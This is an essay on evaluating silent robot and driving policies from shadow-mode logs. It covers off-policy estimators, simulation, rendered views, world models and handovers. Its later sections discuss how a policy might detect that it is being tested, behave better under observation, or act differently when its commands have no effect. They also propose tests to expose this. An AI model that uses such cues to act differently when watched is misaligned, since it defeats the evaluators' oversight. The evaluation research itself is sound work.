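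Doubly robust estimation is usually steadier than importance weighting alone because the weights multiply only the errors of Q, which may be small. Over long runs, though, even small errors get enormous weights. And if the log contains no examples of rolling off, the estimator can't correct Q's errors about that action.

### Policies with memory

Zhang and Jiang call a method model-free if it uses the policy's action probabilities only on histories in the data. An overwritten log contains only those probabilities, and they prove that no model-free method can reliably evaluate every memory-based policy from a reasonable number of logs.

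The proof uses two policies that choose between left and right. Both start by going left, and they choose the same action after any history that includes a step to the right. After a long unbroken series of steps to the left, one goes left again and earns 1, while the other goes right and earns 0. If the logging controller picks directions at random and the series is 20 steps long, only about one log in a million contains the history needed to tell the policies apart.

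Running each policy in a model of the task easily solves this, since each policy then produces the unbroken series by itself. Zhang and Jiang propose fitting a model to the log, running the policy in it, and using the result as the estimate. They prove that, under suitable coverage conditions, the number of logs needed can stay manageable if each observation gives enough information about the hidden state. If only longer stretches of observations give enough information, their guarantee requires a logging controller without memory, which is a poor description of a human operator.

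They suspected that the remaining case, where the controller has memory and only longer stretches reveal the state, was intractable. Two preprints from autumn 2026 prove that it is. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) describes a robot that moves along one of two lanes that look the same. At each step, the robot can keep its lane or pass through a gate that puts it in a particular lane. Two worlds differ only in the lane the robot enters if its first action is "keep". The policy always keeps its lane and receives an average reward of 1/4 in one world and 3/4 in the other.

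Any gate erases the effect of the first step, so a log is informative only if the logging controller never used a gate. The probability of this over H steps is ⅓ · (⅔)^{H−2}. Even when both candidate worlds are fully known, identifying the right one with 90% reliability takes 43 logs of 4 steps, 1,110 logs of 12 steps, or 143,982 logs of 24 steps. Only about six of the 24-step logs would be informative. If the policy were in control, seven runs of any length would be enough.

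The logs look good by the usual criteria. The controller takes every action with a probability of at least one in six, and both lanes appear often. Its later actions also show which lane it is in, because it tends to repeat its last gate. But the logs don't show where the first step would have led. Jajoo presents the example as a worst case, not as typical navigation. He used ChatGPT to develop the arguments and checked the main proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

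*Revealing After Overwriting* (Luo, Zhou et al., 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different construction, in which the number of logs grows in proportion to 4^{H−1}. "Overwriting" here means an event that erases the hidden state, not changes to an action history. The paper studies several remedies, including recording extra evidence before the event. If the extra sensor has an unknown bias, its earlier readings help only when combined with readings from after the event, when the hidden state follows a known distribution and can be used to calibrate the sensor.

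Luo and colleagues also prove that evaluation can work if some function of the later observations doesn't vary too much and its average after every possible history equals the policy's expected future reward. The number of logs needed then grows only polynomially with the length of the run. The guarantee is still far from practical. For 100 steps with one reward between 0 and 1 at the end, coverage constants of 3 and 6, a variation constant of 1 and 1,000 candidate models, the formula gives about 260 billion logs for an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence. The number actually needed may be much lower.

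Real histories may also contain less relevant detail than these proofs allow. Two different ways of driving down an empty pavement can leave a robot with nearly the same beliefs about its position and surroundings. *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* (2026) measures coverage by such beliefs instead of exact histories. This can prevent the exponential growth if the task is smooth enough that similar beliefs lead to similar results.

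### Restarting the recorded scene

Simulation can produce situations that the operator never reached. Koenig, Gutbrod and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation*, propose this for passive HAD, in which a highly automated driving function runs silently in customers' cars. The method has four steps:

1. Combine the sensor data into a model of the scene, using later measurements to improve earlier ones.
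2. Use what each surrounding driver did next to infer what that driver intended.
3. Start a simulation from the real scene, let the silent function drive, and simulate how the other drivers react given their intentions.
4. Check the result for errors and count the distance driven safely.

Koenig and colleagues (2018) match a separate driver model to each surrounding road user. If the policy brakes for no reason, the simulated car behind it can brake too, instead of following its recorded path through the policy's car. The 2017 results cover intention recognition and danger assessment, but not how well the complete simulation predicts real driving. The inferred intentions may be partly wrong for the new situation, since a driver who changed lanes in the recording may have done so in response to the operator's driving.

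Overwriting gives the policy a sensible starting point for such a simulation, because its history up to the restart contains the operator's actions, which match the scene. From then on, the software can add the policy's own simulated actions to the history. This closes both loops, but a policy with three seconds of history still has some of the operator's actions in its input for the first three seconds.

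For the delivery robot, a four-second restart would show most of the speed error but few of its consequences. By the end of it, the commanded speed has fallen to 0.803 m/s, almost its final value, but the robot is only 0.6 metres behind the operator. The gap grows to about 12 metres after a minute, so the simulation would end long before the robot fell far enough behind to miss the green light at a crossing.

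### A virtual vehicle beside the real one

VAAFO, short for virtual assessment of automation in field operation, runs the simulation during the drive. The silent policy controls a virtual vehicle that starts at the real vehicle's position and then goes its own way. Wang transforms the positions of detected objects so that they are correct relative to the virtual vehicle. The standard form of such a transformation is

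p_v = R(−θ_v) · [ x_r + R(θ_r) · p_r − x_v ],

where p_r is the object's position relative to the real vehicle, x_r and x_v are the positions of the real and virtual vehicles, θ_r and θ_v are their headings, and R(θ) rotates a vector by the angle θ. If a cyclist is 6 metres ahead of the operator's robot and the virtual robot is 0.6 metres behind it with the same heading, the virtual robot receives a cyclist 6.6 metres ahead.

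This works for a policy that receives a list of objects, but one that receives camera images would need new images from the virtual vehicle's position. Even with a list, a parked van may hide an object from the real vehicle that would be visible from the virtual one, and no transformation can recover it.

The further apart the two vehicles get, the less the real sensor data apply to the virtual one. Wang therefore gives each virtual vehicle a limited lifetime and starts new ones at regular intervals. For example, with a lifetime of four seconds and a new start every second, four virtual vehicles would run at once, and each could show four seconds of compounding errors.

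*A Needle in a Haystack* (Weber, Thiem and Konigorski, 2021) points out another limit, which is that traffic in VAAFO reacts to the real vehicle and not to the virtual one. If the virtual vehicle slows down and a recorded car behind it doesn't, the two collide virtually. The software then classifies safe driving as dangerous, and somebody has to remove the case by hand. The opposite error also seems possible, since a pedestrian who steps back from the operator's robot clears the path for the virtual one too.

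Other false alarms come from perception errors. *Reduction of Uncertainties for Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Under Parallel Simulations* (Winner, Xiong and Wang, 2021) compares the two vehicles' paths during the drive but assesses safety afterwards, when later measurements can show whether an object existed and where it was.

*Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (Wang, Storms and Winner, 2022) demonstrated VAAFO on two simulated cases and one real one. In later field experiments with pedestrians crossing a road, Wang and colleagues ran several virtual vehicles from different starting states and found previously unknown unsafe situations. For the delivery robot with a timetable, starting some virtual robots a metre behind schedule would show whether the policy speeds up or slows down when the robot is late.

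Weber and colleagues propose replaying the recorded traffic until the tested vehicle departs noticeably from the human's path, after which behaviour models control the other road users. They prefer drone recordings, which capture everybody in the area, but these contain no data from the vehicle's own sensors, so the evaluator has to simulate that data as well.

### Rendering nearby views in advance

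Camera-based policies need images from positions the operator's camera never occupied. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten et al., 2025) generates these images before the evaluation with 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from recorded images and renders it from new viewpoints.

The policy first receives a real observation and plans a path for four seconds. A simulator carries out the whole plan among reacting traffic, scores it for collisions, progress, comfort and similar criteria, and notes where the car ends up. The policy then plans again from each of several rendered views around the place the human reached after those four seconds. The views are 0.5 metres apart sideways, up to 2 metres on either side, and 5 metres apart along the road. A view at distance d from the end of the policy's first plan gets a weight proportional to

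exp(−d²/(2σ²)), with σ² = 0.1.

If distances are in metres, a view half a metre away gets 29% of the weight of a view at the exact spot. The final score is the first plan's score multiplied by the weighted average of the later plans' scores.

Cao and colleagues compared this score with eight-second closed-loop simulations for 83 planners, 37 of them rule-based and 46 learned. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for scoring a single plan in open loop. If the scores are jointly normal, this score puts 85% of pairs of planners in the right order, compared with 81% for the open-loop score. The policy runs about 13 times per scene, compared with 80 times in the closed-loop simulation, but preparing each scene takes one to two hours of computing. Preparing an hour of shadow driving, cut into eight-second scenes, would take 450 to 900 hours of computing.

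The 83 planners received a map and the exact positions of surrounding objects, not camera images, so their correlation doesn't test whether the rendered images are good enough. Cao and colleagues tested this with LTF, a camera-based planner. At the original positions, replacing real images with rendered ones lowered its planning score only from 62.3 to 61.0. At the new positions, the score fell to 44.2, even though its perception was hardly worse. This larger drop therefore seems to come mainly from the unfamiliar situations.

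These situations can even change the ranking. LTF avoided collisions better than a constant-velocity baseline on real observations, scoring 96.2 against 88.8, but worse on the rendered views, scoring 77.7 against 83.2. A log of human driving alone would not have shown this weakness.

Pseudo-simulation restores less of the action-history loop than of the physical loop. A car needs a plausible history at each new position, and Cao and colleagues take it from a similar human drive, so the policy's input again contains somebody else's motion. The delivery robot's policy would probably receive speeds near 1.0 m/s at the new position and command about 0.98 m/s again, so its drift towards 0.80 m/s would stay hidden.

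### Learned world models

A learned world model is a network that predicts the next sensor readings from earlier readings and actions. An evaluator can start the model with a stretch of the shadow log, let the silent policy choose an action, and feed the readings the model predicts back to the policy. Repeating this closes both loops and lets the policy receive camera images without anyone reconstructing each scene. Goff and colleagues describe how comma.ai already uses one to train driving policies.

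For evaluation, the model has to correctly predict the results of actions the operator didn't take. In the delivery robot's log, the operator always stops for cyclists, so no cyclist gets hit. A model trained only on that log could learn that cyclists always pass safely, and predict a clear path even when the policy drives at one. Also training the model on recordings of other controllers, including bad ones, would make this error less likely.

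A world model can predict the log accurately and still be wrong about what happens when the policy acts. Zhang and Jiang give an example of two models that fit every log equally well unless the log contains one particular sequence of actions. The policy always takes that sequence, and the models predict different rewards for it. Replaying the operator's actions in a world model tests the model on the operator's driving, not the policy's. The model's errors can also build up, because each predicted reading becomes part of the input for the next prediction.

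### Artificial observations as a sign of testing

Each method trades the missing feedback for a different assumption:

| Method | Loops restored, and for how long | Main assumption | What the policy receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Both, for about a second in the delivery robot's case | The operator's action probabilities are known | Only real data |
| Fitted Q and doubly robust evaluation | Both, for whole runs if coverage is good | The operator sometimes did what the policy would do | Only real data |
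| Passive HAD | Both, while the simulated traffic stays realistic | Driver models react like the real drivers | Simulated traffic |
| VAAFO | Both, for one lifetime | Traffic would have moved the same way | Real objects at shifted positions |
| Pseudo-simulation | Physical loop, in one jump between two plans of four seconds | Rendered views and borrowed histories are realistic | Rendered images |
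| Learned world model | Both, until prediction errors build up | The model is right about untried actions | Generated readings |

Importance weighting and fitted Q evaluation give the policy no new sign that it is being tested, because it receives only the overwritten log. The simulations can make the test easier to detect. A car that drives through the virtual robot contradicts what the policy has learned about traffic, and simulated drivers may behave more regularly than real ones.

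Rendered images can also be distinguishable from real ones. When Cao and colleagues replaced real images with rendered ones at the same positions, LTF's score for identifying roads, walkways and vehicles fell from 46.0 to 37.6. Its planning hardly changed, but the drop shows that rendering can affect how a network represents a scene. A general-purpose model might even infer that it is in a simulation.

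An evaluator can use the shadow log to check whether simulated observations change the policy's behavior. The evaluator simulates the operator's recorded drive, with the operator's actions in the policy's history, and compares the policy's commands with those it gave on the pavement. The situations and recorded actions are the same, so a consistent difference must come from the simulated observations. If the policy keeps twice as far from pedestrians in the simulation, the evaluator shouldn't count on that caution in deployment.

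## Other ways to run a silent policy

Overwriting makes the policy's action history match the robot's motion, but it cuts both feedback loops. An evaluator could instead keep the policy's own commands in the history, use a policy that takes no action history, or record executed actions in normal operation too. Evaluators can also let the policy drive for short periods, or give it an input that indicates shadow mode.

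### Keeping the policy's own commands

Feeding a silent policy its own past outputs takes the least work, because some policies already receive them in deployment. *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human-Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation* (2026) describes such a policy for a hip exoskeleton, a motorised frame that applies torque to the wearer's hips. The policy receives 18 numbers: two hip angles, two angular velocities and its own two outputs for each of the last three steps. Each output lies between −1 and 1, and the software multiplies it by a preset torque limit before sending it to the motor. The policy receives its past outputs as they were before this scaling, so an evaluator could put it into plain shadow mode just by setting the limit to zero.

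The action-history loop stays closed, but how much that reveals depends on the policy's other inputs. Suppose the delivery robot's rule splits its weight of 0.9 between the recorded speed a and the measured wheel speed m:

c_t = w · a_{t−1} + (0.9 − w) · m_{t−1} + 0.08.

When the policy drives, a and m are equal and the speed settles at 0.80 m/s for any w. In plain shadow mode, m stays at the operator's 1.0 m/s, and the error settles at 0.02/(1 − w):

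| Weight on the recorded speed, w | Error with executed actions in the history | Error with own commands in the history | Error in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 0.6 | 0.02 m/s | 0.05 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 0 | 0.02 m/s | 0.02 m/s | 0.20 m/s |

Plain shadow mode therefore measures only how error grows through the action history. Its drawback is the motion mismatch, which becomes easier to notice as the commands drift from the operator's speed.

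### Leaving out the action history

A policy without an action history has nothing to overwrite, but it may drive worse. In *Acrobotics* (2025), researchers replaced one input at a time with zeros while training a four-legged robot for obstacle courses. Performance deteriorated quickly without the previous action. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) reports a similar loss for a two-legged robot, with the same architecture and training method.

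A policy without a record of its own commands can overcorrect when measurements are delayed. Suppose the delivery robot's policy commands changes in speed, and no sensor yet shows the effect of its last three commands. The robot moves at 0.9 m/s and should move at 1.0 m/s. Without a record, the policy commands an extra 0.1 m/s four times before it measures any change, and the robot reaches 1.3 m/s. With a record, it would command the change once. Large networks also create a delay, because the robot keeps moving while they compute. In *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026), a policy received the states and actions from this interval and learned better when that information was more recent.

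Leaving out the history doesn't fix the shadow log either. The policy in the row with w = 0 uses only measured speed, and its logged error is still a tenth of its error when it controls the robot. Such a policy receives no false record of its actions, but if it remembers earlier sensor readings, it could compare the robot's motion with what it would have done. With the sensor noise and the spread of 0.1 m/s assumed earlier, this comparison gives 0.01 nats per step, or 10 nats in 100 seconds.

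### Recording executed actions in deployment too

Developers can also define the action history as the actions the robot executed, regardless of who or what chose them, in training and deployment as well as in shadow mode. The history then includes commands that a safety filter altered and periods when a human took over, so actions unlike the policy's own are a normal part of its input. The shadow log is the same as with overwriting, and both loops are still cut.

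Training at comma.ai partly prepares a driving policy for motion it didn't command. According to *openpilot 0.11*, the policy trains on its own driving in a learned simulator, which adds lag and errors in steering, gas and brake. The simulated car often moves somewhat differently from the policy's commands, so the training should cover small mismatches, but it doesn't prepare the policy for minutes of someone else's driving.

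The length of a shadow run could still reveal it. Suppose again that human overrides are 50 times as common as shadow runs. If overrides last ten seconds on average, with exponentially distributed lengths, the odds in favour of an override after t seconds are

50 · e^{−t/10}.

The odds are even after 39 seconds, and after two minutes they favour shadow mode by more than 3,000 to 1. To hide a long evaluation, developers would need to include long overrides in training or split the evaluation into short runs. Realistic overrides also take up operators' time, and a policy trained with them might learn to avoid or provoke them.

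### Sharing control with a trusted controller

A component that only measures the robot may not need a trial period in control. For example, comma.ai enabled its steering-delay estimates after checking the data from one release in shadow mode (*openpilot 0.10*). A car's steering delay is much the same whether or not the software uses the estimate. But a policy's actions change the situations it meets, so fully testing it on a real robot requires giving it control.

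Several groups have built ways to share control between a trusted controller and a learning policy. They did so mainly for training, but evaluators can borrow the switching rules. In *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, the system chooses at every step. In one version, the learning agent outputs a number between 0 and 1 along with its action, and it gets control if that number exceeds a threshold. In the other, a learned function Q predicts the total future reward of both proposed actions, and the system executes the agent's action a^a instead of the baseline's a^b if

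Q(s, a^a) > Q(s, a^b).

In the experiment, a simulated point has to reach a goal in a 10-by-10-unit square, and 95% of the scenarios include an obstacle. The baseline heads straight for the goal and gets stuck if the obstacle is in the way. The agent did not reach the goal reliably by itself, even with extra reward for getting closer. Both kinds of switching produced working combinations over five training runs, and the version in which the agent decided was slightly better.

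In that version, though, the agent at first left everything to the baseline when only reaching the goal earned a reward. It began to contribute once the researchers rewarded progress towards the goal or penalised actions that differed from the baseline's. The penalty directly trains the agent to agree with the baseline, so a high agreement score would be weak evidence that the agent is good.

The baseline still acted in more than 90% of steps, and the agent took over mainly behind the obstacle. The result therefore doesn't show how the agent would perform alone, though this isn't a drawback for the researchers, who intend to deploy the two together.

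Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026), in *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, aim for a policy that acts alone. Their learner gets control if its predicted reward exceeds the best value so far in the episode by a set margin. Otherwise it gets control with probability p · λ^k at step k of the episode. Both p and λ rise to 1 during training, after which the baseline policy never acts. On simulated control tasks, the method reached the goal more often than the alternatives throughout training, including after the baseline stopped acting. Under stated assumptions, they also derive a limit on how much performance can drop when the baseline stops acting, but the method doesn't enforce any safety constraints.

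If a system uses predicted reward to decide when the policy takes control, the policy drives mostly where the prediction is favourable, and its results there may be better than elsewhere. Choosing at random avoids this bias in an evaluation. But if the system draws at every step with even odds, the policy keeps control for ten steps in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts, so its errors have little time to compound. Drawing once for a window of several seconds is better.

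### Letting the policy drive until a human steps in

Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, gave the policy control from the start and let an operator take over when it was about to fail. They did this on eight tasks, such as preparing breakfast and boxing books, six of them with real robots. After each of four rounds of 25 episodes, they retrained the policy on the operator's corrections. Average success rose from 25.6% to 93.9%. When they used 100 additional ordinary demonstrations instead, it rose to only 58.3%.

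As with DAgger, the corrections start in situations that the policy's own actions led to. The large difference in success suggests that these situations provide a lot of information that more human driving doesn't.

Ai and colleagues log both the executed and the proposed action at every step, so each takeover is also a short shadow run. However, on one of the robots, the software may issue a command to hold still while it waits for a new plan. The researchers warn that these commands "are not valid counterfactual predictions", so an evaluator would have to mark them in the log.

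Evaluators could also use the takeover rate as a score. Over the four rounds, takeovers per episode fell by 63% and the time under human control by 72%. *ARMADA* (2025), another system with human takeovers, reports that its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of retraining. But the rate also depends on the operator. When three people supervised the same task for Ai and colleagues, presumably with the same starting policy, one was in control for 34.6% of the first round and the other two for about 16%.

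### The risks of a handover

Switching a robot from one controller to another can be dangerous even if both work well. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that walks on stage under the manufacturer's controller and then dances under a learned policy. The researchers start the policy's software before the switch, with the stiffness of its motor commands set to zero. The firmware releases the motors only after the robot has gone limp, so the robot has no torque for 100–200 milliseconds. The new software follows the joints as they sag, catches the robot in the pose it has reached, and fades in a learned balance policy over three seconds.

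Two earlier versions failed. In one, the ankles were too soft and the robot slowly collapsed. In the other, the software moved the joints towards the policy's default pose, which tipped the body forward by 20 degrees within two seconds. Handovers at the end of a dance consistently failed if the robot was still moving, so the researchers trained the robot to end the dance at a standstill. They used a crane to protect the robot during first trials.

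These precautions also limit what a handover can measure. If a four-second handover begins with a three-second fade, the policy has full control for only one second. An evaluator who hands over only at a standstill won't find out what the policy does when it gets control in the middle of a turn.

Limiting the policy's commands has a similar effect. Suppose the software keeps the delivery robot within 0.05 m/s of the operator's speed and records the executed speed. The robot slows to 0.95 m/s and stays there, while the policy keeps commanding 0.935. The log shows that the policy would slow the robot further without the limit, but not that the speed would end up at 0.80.

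An evaluator also learns little about rare failures from short windows. After 300 windows of ten seconds without a failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1% per window. At that rate, the policy would have only a 3% chance of driving for an hour without failing.

### Telling the policy

A policy can use the information that it is in shadow mode only if it has an input for it, such as a sentence in a language model's instructions or a number that is 1 when its commands have no effect. The evaluator can then replay the same histories h with two different notices and measure the average difference

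D = E[ |π(h, "silent") − π(h, "in control")| ].

If the policy always gives the same command for the same input, any difference comes from the notice. If it samples commands with a spread of 0.1 m/s, the evaluator should compare averages. Detecting a shift of 0.01 m/s then takes about 800 commands under each notice. This test works with any action history and adds no physical risk, but it closes neither loop.

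If D is zero, the policy may behave the same with and without control, or it may ignore the notice or treat it as false. Testing the policy with a notice that should change its driving, such as a warning about ice, would at least show whether it uses notices. A policy trained to imitate human drivers will learn to ignore the notice if the notice varies at random during training, because the drivers' actions don't depend on it. No one seems to have published a test of this kind on a robot policy in shadow mode.

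### Concealment or disclosure

The case for concealment is that evaluators want to know how the policy acts when it has control, so the test should resemble deployment. If they always announce shadow mode, a policy that behaves better under observation can infer from a missing announcement that nobody is testing it. A policy that knows its proposals will have no effect may also propose different actions from those it would take if it had control. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for instance, was far safer in *SayDo*'s chat episodes than in the simulator, though the two settings also differed in other ways.

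One argument for telling the policy about the overwrite is that concealment may fail. A capable policy could detect the overwrite through action surprise, and the evaluator wouldn't know when it had. If the policy is told, it has the same information throughout, and the evaluator can measure the effect of telling it.

Overwriting the action history can also give the policy a false record of its own choices. If a general-purpose model learns about the practice, it may stop relying on that history, which it needs to detect a worn motor or a failed brake. Developers who want such a model to report accurately on what it did have a further reason not to alter the history.

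Developers can avoid much of this conflict by always recording executed actions in the history. An operator's action is then a true entry, and developers can tell the policy how the history works without announcing each shadow run. For a general-purpose model, this seems better than overwriting the history only during tests.

| Design | Motion mismatch | Action surprise | Action-history loop | Physical loop | Physical risk from the policy |
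|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting in shadow mode only | Removed | Present | Cut | Cut | None |
| Own commands in the history | Present | None | Closed | Cut | None |
| No action history | None in the record | Only if the policy infers actions from motion | Does not exist | Cut | None in the test, but the policy may drive worse later |
| Executed actions at all times | Removed | Present but ordinary | Cut in shadow mode | Cut in shadow mode | None in the test |
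| Brief control | None beyond ordinary faults | Only from the operator's actions before the handover | Closed while the policy drives | Closed while the policy drives | Some, even with limits |
| Disclosure | Depends on the history, but the notice explains it | Depends on the history, but the notice explains it | Depends on the history | Cut | None |

### A replay comparison followed by handovers

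An evaluator can combine these designs to find out where the policy's errors come from:

1. Record the sensor data and executed actions while an operator drives.
2. Replay this log to the policy three times, with executed actions, its own commands, or a masked action history. Reset the policy's memory before each replay. The policy should have trained with a masked history some of the time, or the mask itself will be unfamiliar.
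3. On new drives, mark moments when a handover would be safe, and let chance decide at which of them the policy gets control for four seconds.
4. Compare the policy's commands in the handovers with its commands in similar situations in the replays.

The delivery robot would need only about 85 handovers, or less than six minutes of control, to estimate its average speed after four seconds to within 0.05 m/s with 95% confidence. This assumes that each command varies by 0.1 m/s and that 90% of every deviation carries over to the next step, so the speed after four seconds varies by about 0.23 m/s. If the operator ends a handover early for safety, it should count as a failure, because dropping it would leave mainly the handovers that went well.

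| Comparison | If the commands match | If they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Own commands and executed actions in the replay | Overwriting hides little error growth through the action history | Errors grow through the history, or the policy reacts to the motion mismatch |
| Masked history and executed actions in the replay | The policy gets what it needs from its other inputs | The policy copies the operator, or needs the history for delay or hidden state |
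| First command after a handover and at similar moments without one | Nothing seems to reveal the switch | Something does, such as a notice or a leftover plan |
| Later commands in the handovers and in the executed-action replay | Errors don't build up within four seconds | Errors compound, or the policy acts differently because it has control |

The handovers help to choose between explanations for an error. With w = 0.6, the delivery robot's error is 0.05 m/s in the replay with its own commands and almost 0.20 m/s after four seconds in control, so most of the growth comes through the measured speed. If an error appears only in the replay, the policy is probably reacting to the motion mismatch. The evaluator can mask the history in a random half of the handovers to test whether the policy is just copying the history or really needs it. If the policy drives better with the mask, it was relying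 on the history too much.

The operator can test whether having control changes the policy's behaviour by recreating the situations from the handovers. For the delivery robot, the operator would drive at 0.80 m/s with the policy silent and executed actions in its history. The rule then commands 0.80 m/s, as it did in control, so the situation alone explains the command. If another policy consistently gave different commands when silent and when in control, despite matching sensor readings and recorded actions, that would be evidence that having control affects its behaviour.
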